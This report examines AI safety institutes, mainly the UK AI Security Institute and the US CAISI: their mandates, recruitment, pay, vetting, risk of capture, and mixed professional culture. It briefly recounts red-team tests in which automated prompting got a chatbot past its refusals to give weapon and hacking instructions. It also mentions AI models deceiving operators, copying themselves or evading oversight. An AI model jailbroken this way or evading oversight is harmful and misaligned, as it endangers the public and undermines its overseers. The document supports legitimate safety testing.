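# Professional culture and capture in AI safety institutes staffed from companies, government and academia

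## What AI safety institutes are and who works in them

An AI safety institute is a body, usually public, that tests advanced AI systems, researches their risks and advises government about them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten countries besides Britain that now have something similar. Most of these bodies have no power over the companies whose products they test.

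The work needs people who understand how the most capable models behave, and many of them work, or used to work, at the few companies that build those models. These companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known in the field as labs. The institutes hire from labs, and also hire civil servants, academics, intelligence officers and people from nonprofit safety groups. In such a mixed-origin institute, some staff inspect the products of their former employers, and some may later return to those companies. It is therefore fair to ask whose habits and interests shape the institute.

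### Testing, research and advice

The British institute (UK AISI below) began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT. Its founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three jobs: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing foundational safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, academics and the public. An evaluation, in the paper's sense, is a systematic assessment of those properties of a system that bear on safety. The early priorities were

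- help that a model could give to someone planning a cyberattack or building a weapon,
- harm to society, for instance through manipulation or biased outputs,
- the strength of the model's safeguards, and
- abilities that might lead to loss of human control, such as deceiving operators or making copies of itself.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a test of a chatbot's safeguards. Four specialists asked the chatbot in various ways for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and the chatbot eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with step-by-step instructions. The institute gives such results to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. The same team needed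 about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Other tests measure ability, such as a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours.

In pre-deployment testing, the institute tests a model before the developer releases it. DSIT (2026) wrote in its annual report that more than 30 advanced models had been tested.

In its job advert *Director AISI*, the AI Security Institute seeks a director who can advise ministers and senior officials in time-critical and high-risk situations. Most such advice stays inside government, but occasionally it is published as an open letter. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote one as the institute's directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

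The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, and develops technical standards as well as running evaluations. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) grouped it with the British and Japanese institutes because all three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

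### What most institutes cannot do

DSIT's founding paper states that the institute "is not a regulator", would take no responsibility for release decisions, and would not certify any system as safe. A lab can still release a model after receiving a worrying test report.

UK AISI cannot require labs to share their models. Labs do so under voluntary agreements, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that changing this would take legislation. In September 2026 the White House asked labs to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews; access resumed after 17 days. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that a member of the House of Lords had asked a year earlier whether the government planned to give the institute binding regulatory functions. The institute still has none. The main exception abroad is the EU AI Office, which does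 the work of an institute and also enforces a law.

It is less clear how much the testers can see of the labs' internal work. The AI Security Institute says on its website that its collaborations give it "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. The Star's article reports that the institute's researchers do not learn how the top models are trained. Both could be true if labs explain their safety methods but withhold training details, though someone who read only the website would probably overestimate the institute's access.

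### Names and dates

The British body has changed its name three times and its home once:

- **April 2023.** The Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million.
- **September 2023.** It became the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- **November 2023.** The government made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute, around the summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The taskforce's research team became the core of the new institute, and its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, stayed on.
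- **February 2025.** It became the AI Security Institute. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a ministerial statement from that month, put national security to the fore.
- **July 2026.** The government broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, as the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* sets out.

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It has been part of NIST throughout.

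### Staff and money

UK AISI has approximately 200 staff, over 100 of them technical, according to the director's advert from June 2026. The institute's website and DSIT's annual report also give more than 100 technical staff. The Star's article gives "roughly 100 employees", which is almost certainly the technical headcount mislabelled as the total. Close to half the institute therefore works in policy, operations, strategy and similar roles, and these staff may have as much say as the testers over what reaches a minister.

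A Bloomberg column that Mint carried in September 2026 mentions £240 million that the institute got in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. These figures must largely describe the same money. The £240 million is the institute's share of a £2 billion settlement for AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, and Highways Magazine says the settlement covers the four financial years from 2026-27 to 2029-30. That averages £60 million a year, close to the £66 million per financial year on the institute's website.

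The Star's article includes a third figure, £360 million of government backing, with no time period. This is probably a running total since 2023, although the taskforce's original £100 million and the later £240 million add up to only £340 million.

CAISI is far smaller than UK AISI. Araujo and colleagues put it at around a dozen staff and a $10 million budget in October 2024, and press reports in 2026 still gave its budget as $10 million a year. UK AISI's annual budget is about $88 million at the exchange rate in The Star's article, nearly nine times as much. A handful of appointments could therefore change CAISI's character in a way that they could not change UK AISI's.

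### What each origin rewards

UK AISI's leaders have come from companies, government and academia. Its director, Henry de Zoete, has been a technology founder and investor and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Of its two research directors, Chris Summerfield leads a laboratory at the University of Oxford and Pawan Mudigonda came from Google DeepMind. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before becoming the institute's chief technology officer. Since the autumn of 2026 she has been its vice-chair while holding a part-time fellowship at Stanford (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Adam Beaumont, interim director in the spring of 2026, had been a top AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

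People from these places have learned to count different things as good work. The differences are tendencies, and plenty of individuals don't fit them.

Labs reward speed, confidentiality and work at scale. They value a result most when it improves a model that millions of people will use, and less if a competitor gets there first. This competition also makes an unreleased model a trade secret. DSIT's founding paper observed that in 2023 most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, where outsiders could not verify the results.

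**The civil service** rewards political neutrality, procedure and accountability for public money. Officials serve whichever party governs and should be able to show that their decisions followed the rules. This conflicts most visibly with lab habits in hiring. In the market for AI specialists, people normally start work one week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission, which regulates civil service appointments, requires fair and open competition by default. A department that wants to skip the competition must make a case for an exception, and the Commission publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts. Lab researchers see this process as delay, while officials see it as protection against ministers and managers giving public jobs to their friends.

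The institute is also accountable to Parliament, so a slow reply to a meeting request can be a more serious matter than it would be at a startup. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained to the institute's director that a meeting requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the date then offered fell in a recess. It told him that this was not how it expected public institutions to treat Parliament.

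Academia rewards publishing under one's own name and winning the approval of independent peer reviewers. UK AISI's study of how AI models persuade people appeared in *Science*, one of the most prestigious journals. But the institute also keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies, and academics who work on that part give up the publications that an academic career usually depends on.

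**Security agencies** also reward secrecy, but while labs want to protect a commercial lead, intelligence agencies want to protect sources and keep useful knowledge from enemies. DSIT's founding paper argued that only governments can run evaluations that touch on national security, since these require very sensitive knowledge. Officers from this background bring that knowledge, and they are used to thinking about adversaries and sharing information only with those who need it.

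**Nonprofit safety groups** reward commitment to preventing catastrophe from AI. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has funded and staffed much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. Colleagues in these groups respect people who took the danger seriously early and gave up money to work on it.

UK AISI describes this blend as "a startup in the government", with the authority of the state and the agility of the private sector. That description covers two of the five origins and leaves unclear who yields when agility and procedure conflict.

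### What capture would mean for a body that does not regulate

The classic account of capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He treated this as an exchange in which an industry offers votes and money, and the state can in return provide subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes and fix prices. Each firm has a lot at stake, so the industry organises, while members of the public each lose too little to do the same.

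In Stigler's theory capture is the normal result, so the theory is not much help in telling a captured agency from a sound one. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). They define capture as the consistent or repeated shift of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interest of the regulated industry, through the intent and action of that industry. Anyone who alleges capture has to give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry caused the shift. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, and weak if the regulation still does some good but less than it should.

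An institute that sets no prices and grants no licences has none of Stigler's favours to sell. It does have four things that an interested party might want to bend:

- **The research agenda.** Somebody chooses which risks get tested. DSIT's founding paper listed biased outputs and discrimination among the early priorities, and the examples of research areas on the institute's website today include neither.
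- **The findings.** A red team, the specialists who attack a model to find its weaknesses, can stop after six hours or after six weeks, and can describe the same weakness as serious or as minor.
- **The decision to publish.** The New York Times agreed not to name the chatbot that gave out the anthrax recipe, for safety reasons. The same silence would also spare a company embarrassment, and from outside it is hard to tell which purpose a given silence serves.
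- **The advice.** What officials tell ministers in private is the hardest of the four to check.

Capture here means the lasting diversion of a public body from the public interest to the interest of one group, through that group's own action. This definition keeps most of Carpenter and Moss's standard but changes it in two ways. The captor can be any group, not only the regulated industry, and the group need not have intended the result. The second change makes room for cultural capture, which works through shared identity, status and social ties, without bribes, threats or promised jobs. Because dropping intent makes capture easier to allege, the evidence of an actual and repeated diversion has to be stronger.

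Much of what looks like capture does not meet this standard. Suppose a lab points out a bug in a test, and the testers check, agree and correct the score upwards. The lab has influenced the finding in its own favour, but the finding is now more accurate. An institute that refused this ordinary kind of influence would do worse science. Honest agreement is not capture either. According to the column in Mint, many of UK AISI's staff privately want more government intervention in AI. Many people in safety groups want the same, as do the heads of several labs, at least in public. If the staff reached that view by looking at what the models do, nobody has captured them. How they treat a result that their friends dislike would be better evidence of whether they are captured.

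The same three questions apply to every possible captor:

1. What would the institute have done if it had followed only its public mandate?
2. Did its agenda, findings, publications or advice depart from that more than once, in one group's favour?
3. Did something that the group did, with money, people, access, orders or social ties, bring the departure about?

Capture by a company is fairly easy to judge against an institute's mandate, since no institute was set up to help a lab sell models. Capture by a movement is harder to judge, because the movement's members sincerely believe they are acting for the public and may be right. The test is whether the institute kept favouring the movement's concerns after the evidence pointed elsewhere, not how many members it has on staff.

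Government is the most awkward case because the institute belongs to it. Ministers pay for the work and may lawfully change its priorities, and when they do so openly they can be held to account. It would be capture, however, if ministers repeatedly buried test results because they embarrassed the party in power. A foreign government can also capture an institute. The White House was an interested party when it made its request of September 2026, and UK AISI lost 17 days of access as a result. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri report no softened findings or altered advice resulting from the request, so the evidence so far shows leverage over the institute but not capture.

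## How staff are recruited and who is filtered out

Applicants for technical jobs at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) submit a CV and a short written statement, take one or two skills tests and sit two to four interviews, including one with the leadership, according to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. The process is longer for some posts. *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, an AISI advert that closed in September 2026, lists six stages: a written application, a screening interview about skills, motivation and fit, a take-home test, a technical interview with a specialist on the staff, a behavioural interview, and half an hour with senior leaders.

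Applicants for policy and operations jobs do not take the coding tests. They also do not have to answer in the STAR format (situation, task, action, result), which is common in civil service interviews. Career officials have practice with that format, so dropping it removes one of their advantages over outsiders.

People can also register interest when there is no vacancy. At least four of the eight listings on the AI Security Institute's job board in October 2026 were expressions of interest, including one for a research director. Under the institute's *Expression of Interest* for work on controlling AI agents, the talent team contacts people if a suitable role comes up there or in a related government team.

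### Employees, secondees and term appointments

UK AISI advertises direct employment on special technical pay. Its careers page mentions secondments and consulting contracts only in a footnote, which warns that benefits may differ, and doesn't give the number of people who join that way. It is also unclear how many employees have fixed-term contracts. A commercial job site's copy of the institute's advert for *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards* is labelled "permanent contract", but the site may have added the label.

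In a 2026 notice for technical staff, the American institute, CAISI, uses direct-hire authority, which applies to occupations where NIST has a severe shortage of candidates. Nobody rates or ranks the applicants, and the usual preference for military veterans does not apply. Everyone who meets the minimum requirements goes forward to the selecting official, so that official has a lot of freedom to choose. The appointment can run for up to four years without a new competition. CAISI may impose a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the recruit receives written certification that keeping them on advances the public interest.

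NIST's Professional Research Experience Program lets people work with its researchers through an academic institution. *NIST PREP AI Computer Scientist*, an advert from the university consortium SURA, is for one such post. NIST also takes on associate researchers for a year at a time, who work beside its own scientists but are not federal employees. The associate post described here was in NIST's AI Technology Group, outside CAISI, so these routes show how people can join the parent agency's work but are little evidence of who does CAISI's testing.

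### Pay

| Post | Annual pay | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI technical staff | £65,000–£145,000 | Direct employment |
| CAISI research scientist | $120,579–$195,200 | US citizens only |
| NIST computer scientist, through a university | $80,000–$150,000 | Professional Research Experience Program |
| NIST associate researcher in AI | $80,000 | One year, renewable |
| Alan Turing Institute post with high security clearance | £45,505–£51,465 | Two years, fixed |

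The CAISI figures come from NIST's December 2025 notice, *Apply on USAJobs*. The last row comes from a June 2026 advert by The Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for data science and AI.

UK AISI pays its technical staff an ordinary base salary plus a technical allowance. At the highest advertised level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base, so here it is worth about £21,600 a year. A policy official on a similar base without the allowance would earn roughly half as much as a tester at that level.

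The Star reported in May 2026 that the pay ceiling for everyone below the senior leaders is £145,000 (about $195,000), almost identical to the top of CAISI's range. It also reported that many of the staff turned down "multimillion-dollar" packages at AI companies. Even a $2 million package would be about ten times the ceiling, but these offers probably include company shares and are not typical lab salaries. A junior engineer would give up much less.

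Some staff call their time at the institute a "tour of duty", the military term for a posting of limited length. The phrase presents the pay cut as a temporary sacrifice for the country. It also implies that they will return to other work, even if their contract has no end date.

The same salary can be a pay rise for an academic. UK AISI's lowest technical band starts more than £13,000 above the top of the Turing Institute's range. Pay therefore favours academics over lab staff, and among lab staff it favours those who are young, already rich or strongly committed to the work. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, was 25 in May 2026 and had chosen the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. That choice would be harder for a 40-year-old with a family and a large mortgage.

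### Nationality and vetting

UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and will sponsor their visas. Its other roles fall under the civil service's nationality rules, which require Commonwealth citizenship, settled status or something similar. An American with no other status in Britain can therefore join the red team but normally cannot take a policy job. As a result, UK AISI can recruit testers from the labs' international workforce, while its policy staff are more likely to have longer ties to Britain. CAISI's notice for a research scientist required US citizenship, which excludes all non-citizens working at American labs and universities.

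Security vetting further narrows the pool of candidates for UK AISI. Every recruit needs a criminal record check and a basic clearance, and the institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check. Some posts also require the more demanding Security Clearance or Developed Vetting. The careers page lists two or more years of recent UK residence as the usual requirement for Security Clearance, while the advert for the chemical and biological post lists five. That post also requires Developed Vetting, for which the advert suggests around ten years of residence.

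Of all the filters, the clearance requirement most plainly favours people from government. A biologist who moved to London in 2018 to work for a lab would still not have met the residence requirement in 2026. A British academic who never left the country would meet it, and an intelligence officer may already hold the clearance, which the advert counts as a plus.

Security clearance continues to filter staff after they have joined. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that clearance rules can stop experts without a long history of UK residence from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. A tester from a lab might find a weakness but have to let a colleague with higher clearance explain it to the security services. The application form for the chemical and biological post also asks whether candidates are citizens of the UK, the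 US, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. These countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so the answer probably affects what a recruit is allowed to see.

GovInsider also reports a complaint that name-blind recruitment and standardised panels can make it harder to recognise people with rare technical skills. This is plausible because a person's reputation in a small field is useful information, but hiding names also makes it harder for recruiters to hire their acquaintances.

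### Experience and secrecy

The technical adverts require prior experience of the work. Candidates for the chemical and biological post must have worked directly with biological AI models and have practical experience of training, adapting or evaluating models. CAISI requires at least a year of specialised experience in machine learning or software at a fairly senior level, and does not accept education as a substitute. A doctorate alone would not qualify anyone, although doctoral research and unpaid work might count as experience.

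This requirement excludes most career civil servants from the testing jobs. Its effect on candidates from other backgrounds depends on the kind of model. University biologists can work with protein-design models, and academics and nonprofit researchers can run experiments on language models that are open to outsiders. Hardly anyone outside the AI companies has trained one of the largest language models, so an institute that wanted that experience would have to hire from the companies it tests.

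The chemical and biological advert lists desirable backgrounds in the Ministry of Defence, public health bodies, universities, frontier labs, biotech companies and national security organisations. It does not name nonprofit safety groups, but familiarity with AI safety frameworks counts in a candidate's favour, and people in those groups tend to have it.

CAISI has also advertised for a social scientist to manage its partnerships with frontier labs and deliver technical guidelines. Such posts let in people who could not pass a machine-learning test. They also put someone without that background in charge of a relationship that testing depends on.

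Limits on publication are harder to see in the adverts. UK AISI promises "opportunities to publish", and the chemical and biological advert asks for discretion about research that could be misused but does not state how much of the work stays private. Secrecy should put off more academics than people from labs and intelligence agencies. This is an inference from what each career rewards, since nobody has published a survey of people who chose not to apply.

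### Attraction, selection and attrition

Even if all these filters were neutral, the staff might still grow alike. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that "the attributes of people" fundamentally determine how an organisation behaves (quoted in Jackson and Chung, 2008, *The People Make the Place Complicated*). In his model, people are drawn to organisations whose members resemble them (attraction), organisations choose applicants who resemble the existing members (selection), and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave (attrition). Each round makes the staff a little more uniform, which affects who is drawn to apply next, and this can happen without anyone intending it.

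Likeness here means having similar personalities, values and goals, so a virologist, a programmer and a diplomat can be alike despite very different CVs.

Tests of the model have given mixed results. *Do People Make the Place?*, an early study, compared people who had job offers from the same two organisations but accepted different ones. If people are attracted to organisations whose members are like them, the two groups should have differed. They differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured, and the study found "only weak support" for the attraction step. Later research has found more support for the claim that organisations end up more homogeneous over time, with both direct and indirect evidence. Occupation complicates such findings, because engineers may resemble other engineers wherever they work. None of this research was about AI institutes.

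The available evidence on UK AISI fits the first two steps fairly well. Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming the institute's chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he writes that he moved because safety research was moving too slowly, governments could help coordinate safer decisions, and he felt uneasy in a lab about work that might also speed up AI. He consulted many people first, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice. He found "a sense of common goals throughout", with disagreements mostly about strategy and detail. He then invited readers to apply if some of this resonated with them, which uses Schneider's attraction step to recruit.

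The institute's vacancies appeared on Effective Altruism's job board in the spring of 2026. Advertising there brings in more applicants, but many will already share a view of which problems matter most. The chemical and biological advert lists "mission orientation" among its requirements, and the screening interview covers motivation and fit. An employer has good reason to want people who care about the work, but these criteria can also screen out a capable sceptic who thinks the institute has its priorities wrong.

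The skills tests and vetting have the opposite effect, because they admit people for reasons unrelated to shared beliefs. Technical and non-technical staff also pass through different filters, so under Schneider's model, the institute might well end up with two fairly uniform groups. That would be more awkward for an institute with staff from different sectors than a single shared outlook, particularly if only one group could attend the classified meetings.

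Attrition fits the model less well. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several UK AISI employees had gone on sick leave because of stress, amid tight schedules for testing unreleased models and worry about the technology itself. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* relays the report, in which a former employee said the culture was stressful and at times toxic because staff believed they were working on the world's most important problem. If so, the institute may be exhausting some of the people who fit it best. GovInsider's article points to a more ordinary cause of frustration, the public sector's rigid promotion structures.

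### Where leavers go

No institute appears to publish figures on where its staff came from or where they go next. The public record covers people prominent enough to have their moves announced, and probably misses most junior staff.

The largest known departure from UK AISI came in June 2026, when Irving and two members of the institute's Alignment Team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, helped to found Resolution, a nonprofit research organisation based mainly in Berkeley. More of the team's researchers joined them. They wanted to do theoretical work that might give confidence in an AI system before anyone trains it. They decided against joining a lab, partly because it is easier to speak loudly about bad news from outside one. They were not misfits and had not rejected the institute's aims. Resolution acknowledges that it may now compete with other groups for the same few experienced researchers.

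Resolution can afford to compete with AI safety institutes for staff. *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports one philanthropic grant to Resolution that is nearly twice UK AISI's annual budget. Resolution pays well above nonprofit and academic norms, though it does not try to match the value of shares in AI labs. An institute that worries only about losing people to companies would overlook Resolution as a competitor.

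Others have moved within government or left for reasons other than a better offer. From August 2025, Jade Leung split her time between the institute and a post as the Prime Minister's AI adviser (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). According to the Cabinet Office, she gave up both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances and stayed on as vice-chair. Chris Fall resigned as head of CAISI in July 2026 after three months (Transformer, *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*).

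The clearest recent move from British AI policy to a lab was made by Matt Clifford, Leung's predecessor as adviser in the Prime Minister's office. He took a global lobbying role with Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. In a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this a clear conflict of interest. Clifford's case shows that a lab will hire people who know how government works as well as people who can build models, so the institute's policy staff may get offers too.

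## How a mixed staff forms a shared way of working

Staff hired from labs, the civil service and universities still have to agree on how to do the work and how to tell whether they have done it well. Management scholars call an institute like this a hybrid organisation, meaning one that combines the norms and goals of two or more kinds of institution. One of the best-known studies of how hybrids hire is about organisations in Bolivia that make small loans.

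### Two lenders in Bolivia

Battilana and Dorado (2010), in *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations*, compared two commercial microfinance lenders, Banco Solidario (BancoSol) and Caja de Ahorro y Préstamo Los Andes. Both lent small sums to poor people who ran tiny businesses and had to cover their own costs as a bank does. Their loan officers needed to care both whether a loan helped the borrower and whether the borrower would repay. When BancoSol grew out of a nonprofit in 1992, hardly anyone had experience of doing both.

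The microfinance bank BancoSol hired experienced people from social work and finance and planned to teach each group the other's trade, but the training didn't work. The two groups resented each other and fought so much that the bank could hardly operate. Los Andes, which opened three years later, learned from this and hired university graduates with almost no work experience, whom it trained as loan officers. It grew more slowly at first because novices take time to train, but its method proved more sustainable, and BancoSol later moved towards it. Los Andes kept to the method. Zegada (2011), a regional manager at the bank, said that it recruited only beginners and trained them young so that every employee would share its core values.

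Battilana and Dorado attribute the difference to identity. If staff all see themselves as the same kind of professional, they are less likely to split into rival groups based on their old professions. Organizations create that identity mainly through hiring and early training, though the study also found limits to how much tension these can remove.

Two lenders are a small sample, and they differed in more than hiring. Los Andes could learn from BancoSol's mistakes, and it tied its loan officers' pay to both the number and the quality of their loans. A good pay scheme might have eased the conflict between BancoSol's bankers and social workers too.

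A mixed staff can also fail without open conflict. Kent and Dacin observe in *Bankers at the Gate* that commercial banking increasingly displaced the original aim of relieving poverty across microfinance, and argue that this can happen inadvertently. BancoSol, despite its quarrels, kept making small loans to very small businesses in its early years. An institute's staff could likewise get on well while one profession's habits gradually displaced the others, so harmony among them is weak evidence that the institute is balanced.

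### Which lender the institutes resemble

Judging by their adverts for technical posts, UK AISI and CAISI hire as BancoSol did, looking for people who already know how to train or test models. UK AISI puts these recruits alongside experienced officials. The Los Andes method of training graduates with no relevant experience would be hard to copy. Such a graduate can't judge whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen is correct, and labs would release many new models while the graduate was learning. Long training is also less worthwhile when recruits see the job as a "tour of duty" or, as at CAISI, hold an appointment that can end after four years.

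BancoSol's quarrels may still be a poor guide to what will happen at an institute. BancoSol wanted each recruit to become part banker and part social worker, whereas an institute does not need its red team to draft briefings for ministers. Separate jobs give people fewer occasions to clash, but they also make it easier for two groups with separate identities to form, the outcome Battilana and Dorado warn against.

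The groups at BancoSol also had different ideas of what the bank was for. If Irving was right in 2024 that UK AISI's staff share the same goals, arguments at the institute should be milder than those at BancoSol, and more of them should be about method.

UK AISI slightly resembles Los Andes. In his 2026 farewell essay, *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recommends the institute to people early in their careers, partly because senior researchers will mentor them. Several of the institute's leaders came from labs, so young recruits with few fixed habits may learn the job from people who formed their own habits at OpenAI or DeepMind.

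An organisation's origins can also have the opposite effect from what an outsider would expect. *Inside the hybrid organization* (Pache and Santos, 2010) found that hybrid organisations from the commercial sector, which lacked legitimacy at first, adopted mostly social practices to gain acceptance. An institute with many former lab employees faces a similar suspicion, and might respond by being conspicuously strict with labs or about procedure. This is an analogy, since the finding concerns whole organisations outside AI, but it is a reason not to predict an institute's conduct from its staff's CVs alone.

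### Cooperation without full agreement

Two ideas from the study of science explain how people can work together without sharing an identity or even agreeing about what they are doing.

The historian Peter Galison developed the idea of a trading zone in *Image and Logic* (1997), a history of particle physics. Theorists, experimenters and instrument builders had different training and standards of proof, yet they worked together for decades. Galison compared them to peoples who trade with each other. They may value the same goods for entirely different reasons, and they need only a limited common language for the exchange. That language may begin as a pidgin, a simplified speech that is nobody's mother tongue, and may grow into a full language that newcomers learn as their first.

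The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer proposed the second idea in a 1989 article about a zoology museum at Berkeley. The museum depended on professional biologists, amateur collectors, trappers and a wealthy patron. They cooperated through what Star and Griesemer called boundary objects, which each group can use for its own purposes but which stay recognisably the same for all of them. One example was a map of California. The collectors' version showed trails and campsites, and the biologists' version had the same outline but showed ecological zones. The museum also gave collectors standard instructions for preserving an animal and recording where they had caught it. A trapper who followed the instructions produced usable data without learning any theory.

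Working together through a boundary object takes much less talk than working in a trading zone, where people have to talk to each other until they share a vocabulary.

UK AISI has something like a common working language, with terms drawn from several fields. "Red team" comes from military exercises, "safety case" from industries such as nuclear power, and "benchmark" from computing. The institute calls its trials of whether a model helps people do harm "uplift studies", and compares them to randomised trials in medicine. This mix is mild evidence against the idea that one profession dominates the institute. The institute has also taught some of this vocabulary to the rest of government. Peter Wallich, formerly a senior AI risk adviser there, told GovInsider that a course he developed with a colleague had reached more than 400 civil servants.

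In his first few days, Irving had to check the technical details in the wording of the Seoul commitments, in which AI companies promised to identify and manage the risks of their models. He could correct a technical phrase, and the diplomats could use the correction, without either side having to learn the other's profession.

### Inspect, safety cases and thresholds

Inspect is the institute's software for running evaluations. Each evaluation is a program that gives a model a set of tasks and scores the results. The institute released the software for anyone to use, and AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* reported in 2024 that other governments and some leading developers had adopted it. The institute added dozens of ready-made evaluations to Inspect at that point.

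Among technical people, Inspect works much like the Berkeley museum's collecting instructions. A tester in London and an engineer at a lab can run the same test and compare scores even if they disagree about whether the test matters. Inspect does less to connect testers with officials, who see a score or a paragraph in a briefing but don't normally read the code. Galison's idea only partly fits Inspect, because the programmers who use it mostly spoke the same language already.

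A shared tool can also lead staff to overlook the same things, because such software is most convenient for tests that a computer can run and score by the hundred. The institute says that no single test is enough, and it also uses expert red-teaming and trials with human users. It is unclear from outside whether those slower methods keep their share of staff time when the schedule is tight.

**A safety case** is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a broad claim, such as "this model will not help anyone build a weapon", into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The simplest safety case is that the model is too weak to do serious harm. Once that is no longer true, the argument has to rest on safeguards, monitoring or the model's own aims.

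By 2024 Irving was spending most of his time at the institute on research into safety cases for loss of control. Safety cases suit a mixed staff because everyone can see when the argument has a gap. Researchers see the gap as an unsolved problem, and officials see it as a reason to withhold assurance.

The institute started a safety case team soon after Irving arrived and later split it into several teams. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that it did so because different risks need different kinds of oversight. For biological misuse, developers agree on many details of the threat and have safeguards in place, so the institute can attack those safeguards and report what breaks. For loss of control, people disagree about whether the threat is plausible. When the institute began that research, no developer had defences to attack, so its researchers simulated some and attacked those. OpenAI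 and Anthropic have since deployed their own monitors. Using safety cases as a common format evidently did not remove the need for specialists who work in quite different ways. Irving does not describe how officials used the safety cases.

**A capability threshold**, the clearest boundary object of the three, is a level of ability at which a model should have extra safeguards. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 28 international partners agreed that frontier models should not exhibit certain capabilities without appropriate mitigations. They named help with chemical and biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight. According to AISI, work with companies and academics to define specific thresholds came afterwards. The partners could agree early because each could interpret "appropriate mitigations" differently.

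No published account describes an institute's staff arguing over a threshold, so the following example is invented. Suppose the threshold is "significant help to a novice in making a biological weapon", and the institute uses a harmless stand-in task to test whether a model meets it. Of the 40 novices who use only the internet, 12 succeed, compared with 18 of the 40 who also use the model.

A researcher sees a difference of 15 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −6 to +36 points. The study can't rule out that the model made no difference, so the researcher wants more participants.

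An official wants to know whether the model has crossed the threshold. The answer affects what to tell ministers, whether to press the company for stronger safeguards, and how the government would later defend its decision.

A security specialist asks what explains the six extra successes. If the model helped people past the step where amateurs usually fail, the result is alarming even with 40 participants. But a much larger difference might not matter if the model only gave them information they could have found in a library. The specialist may also know something about real attackers that the researcher isn't cleared to hear.

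Staff from companies, government and academia can use the word "threshold" for months without noticing that they mean different things by it. They find out when a result falls near the threshold, which is also when a company has most at stake and the institute has least time. Agreeing in advance on how large the study should be, what margin decides the result and which step counts would make the threshold less flexible and more useful.

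### Publication and secrecy

The institute has partly settled this conflict by publishing methods and holding back some results. AISI said in 2024 that it could not release all its findings because they often contained sensitive material, but it published some lessons from its testing and released Inspect for free. This gives academics some public work to their name and lets security staff keep the dangerous details private.

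Staff from security agencies and from labs can agree that a result is "sensitive" and never discuss why, so a company's commercial reason can be mistaken for a security reason even if nobody lies. Staff could reduce this problem by recording why they withheld each result, even if the record stayed secret.

### Speed and procedure

Some of the friction between the institute's startup habits and civil service procedure has eased. GovInsider reports that the institute piloted "Class Approvals", which allow quicker hiring but keep standards for interviews and oversight. *Reflections on AISI* says that friction with government has fallen in many ways. Irving thinks that a team that turns its freedom into results tends to receive more freedom.

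Wallich's complaints to GovInsider about promotion and clearance are compatible with the more positive account. A chief scientist with access to senior officials is likely to get an obstacle removed sooner than a junior engineer who wants a promotion. If freedom depends on results, it can also shrink after a bad year or go mainly to teams whose results please people in government.

Working quickly also has drawbacks, and tight testing schedules may have contributed to the sick leave among staff. Some procedures serve people outside the institute, such as the parliamentary committee that had to wait for a meeting.

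### Uncertainty and the need for an answer

Ministers have to make some decisions before the evidence is good. Irving thinks governments should work both on risks that are already here and on risks that may never appear. The hard part is briefing a minister on a risk that may never appear without making it sound as if it is already here.

The institute's formal solution is to divide the labour. It runs tests that provide what AISI called "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene", and elected politicians make those decisions.

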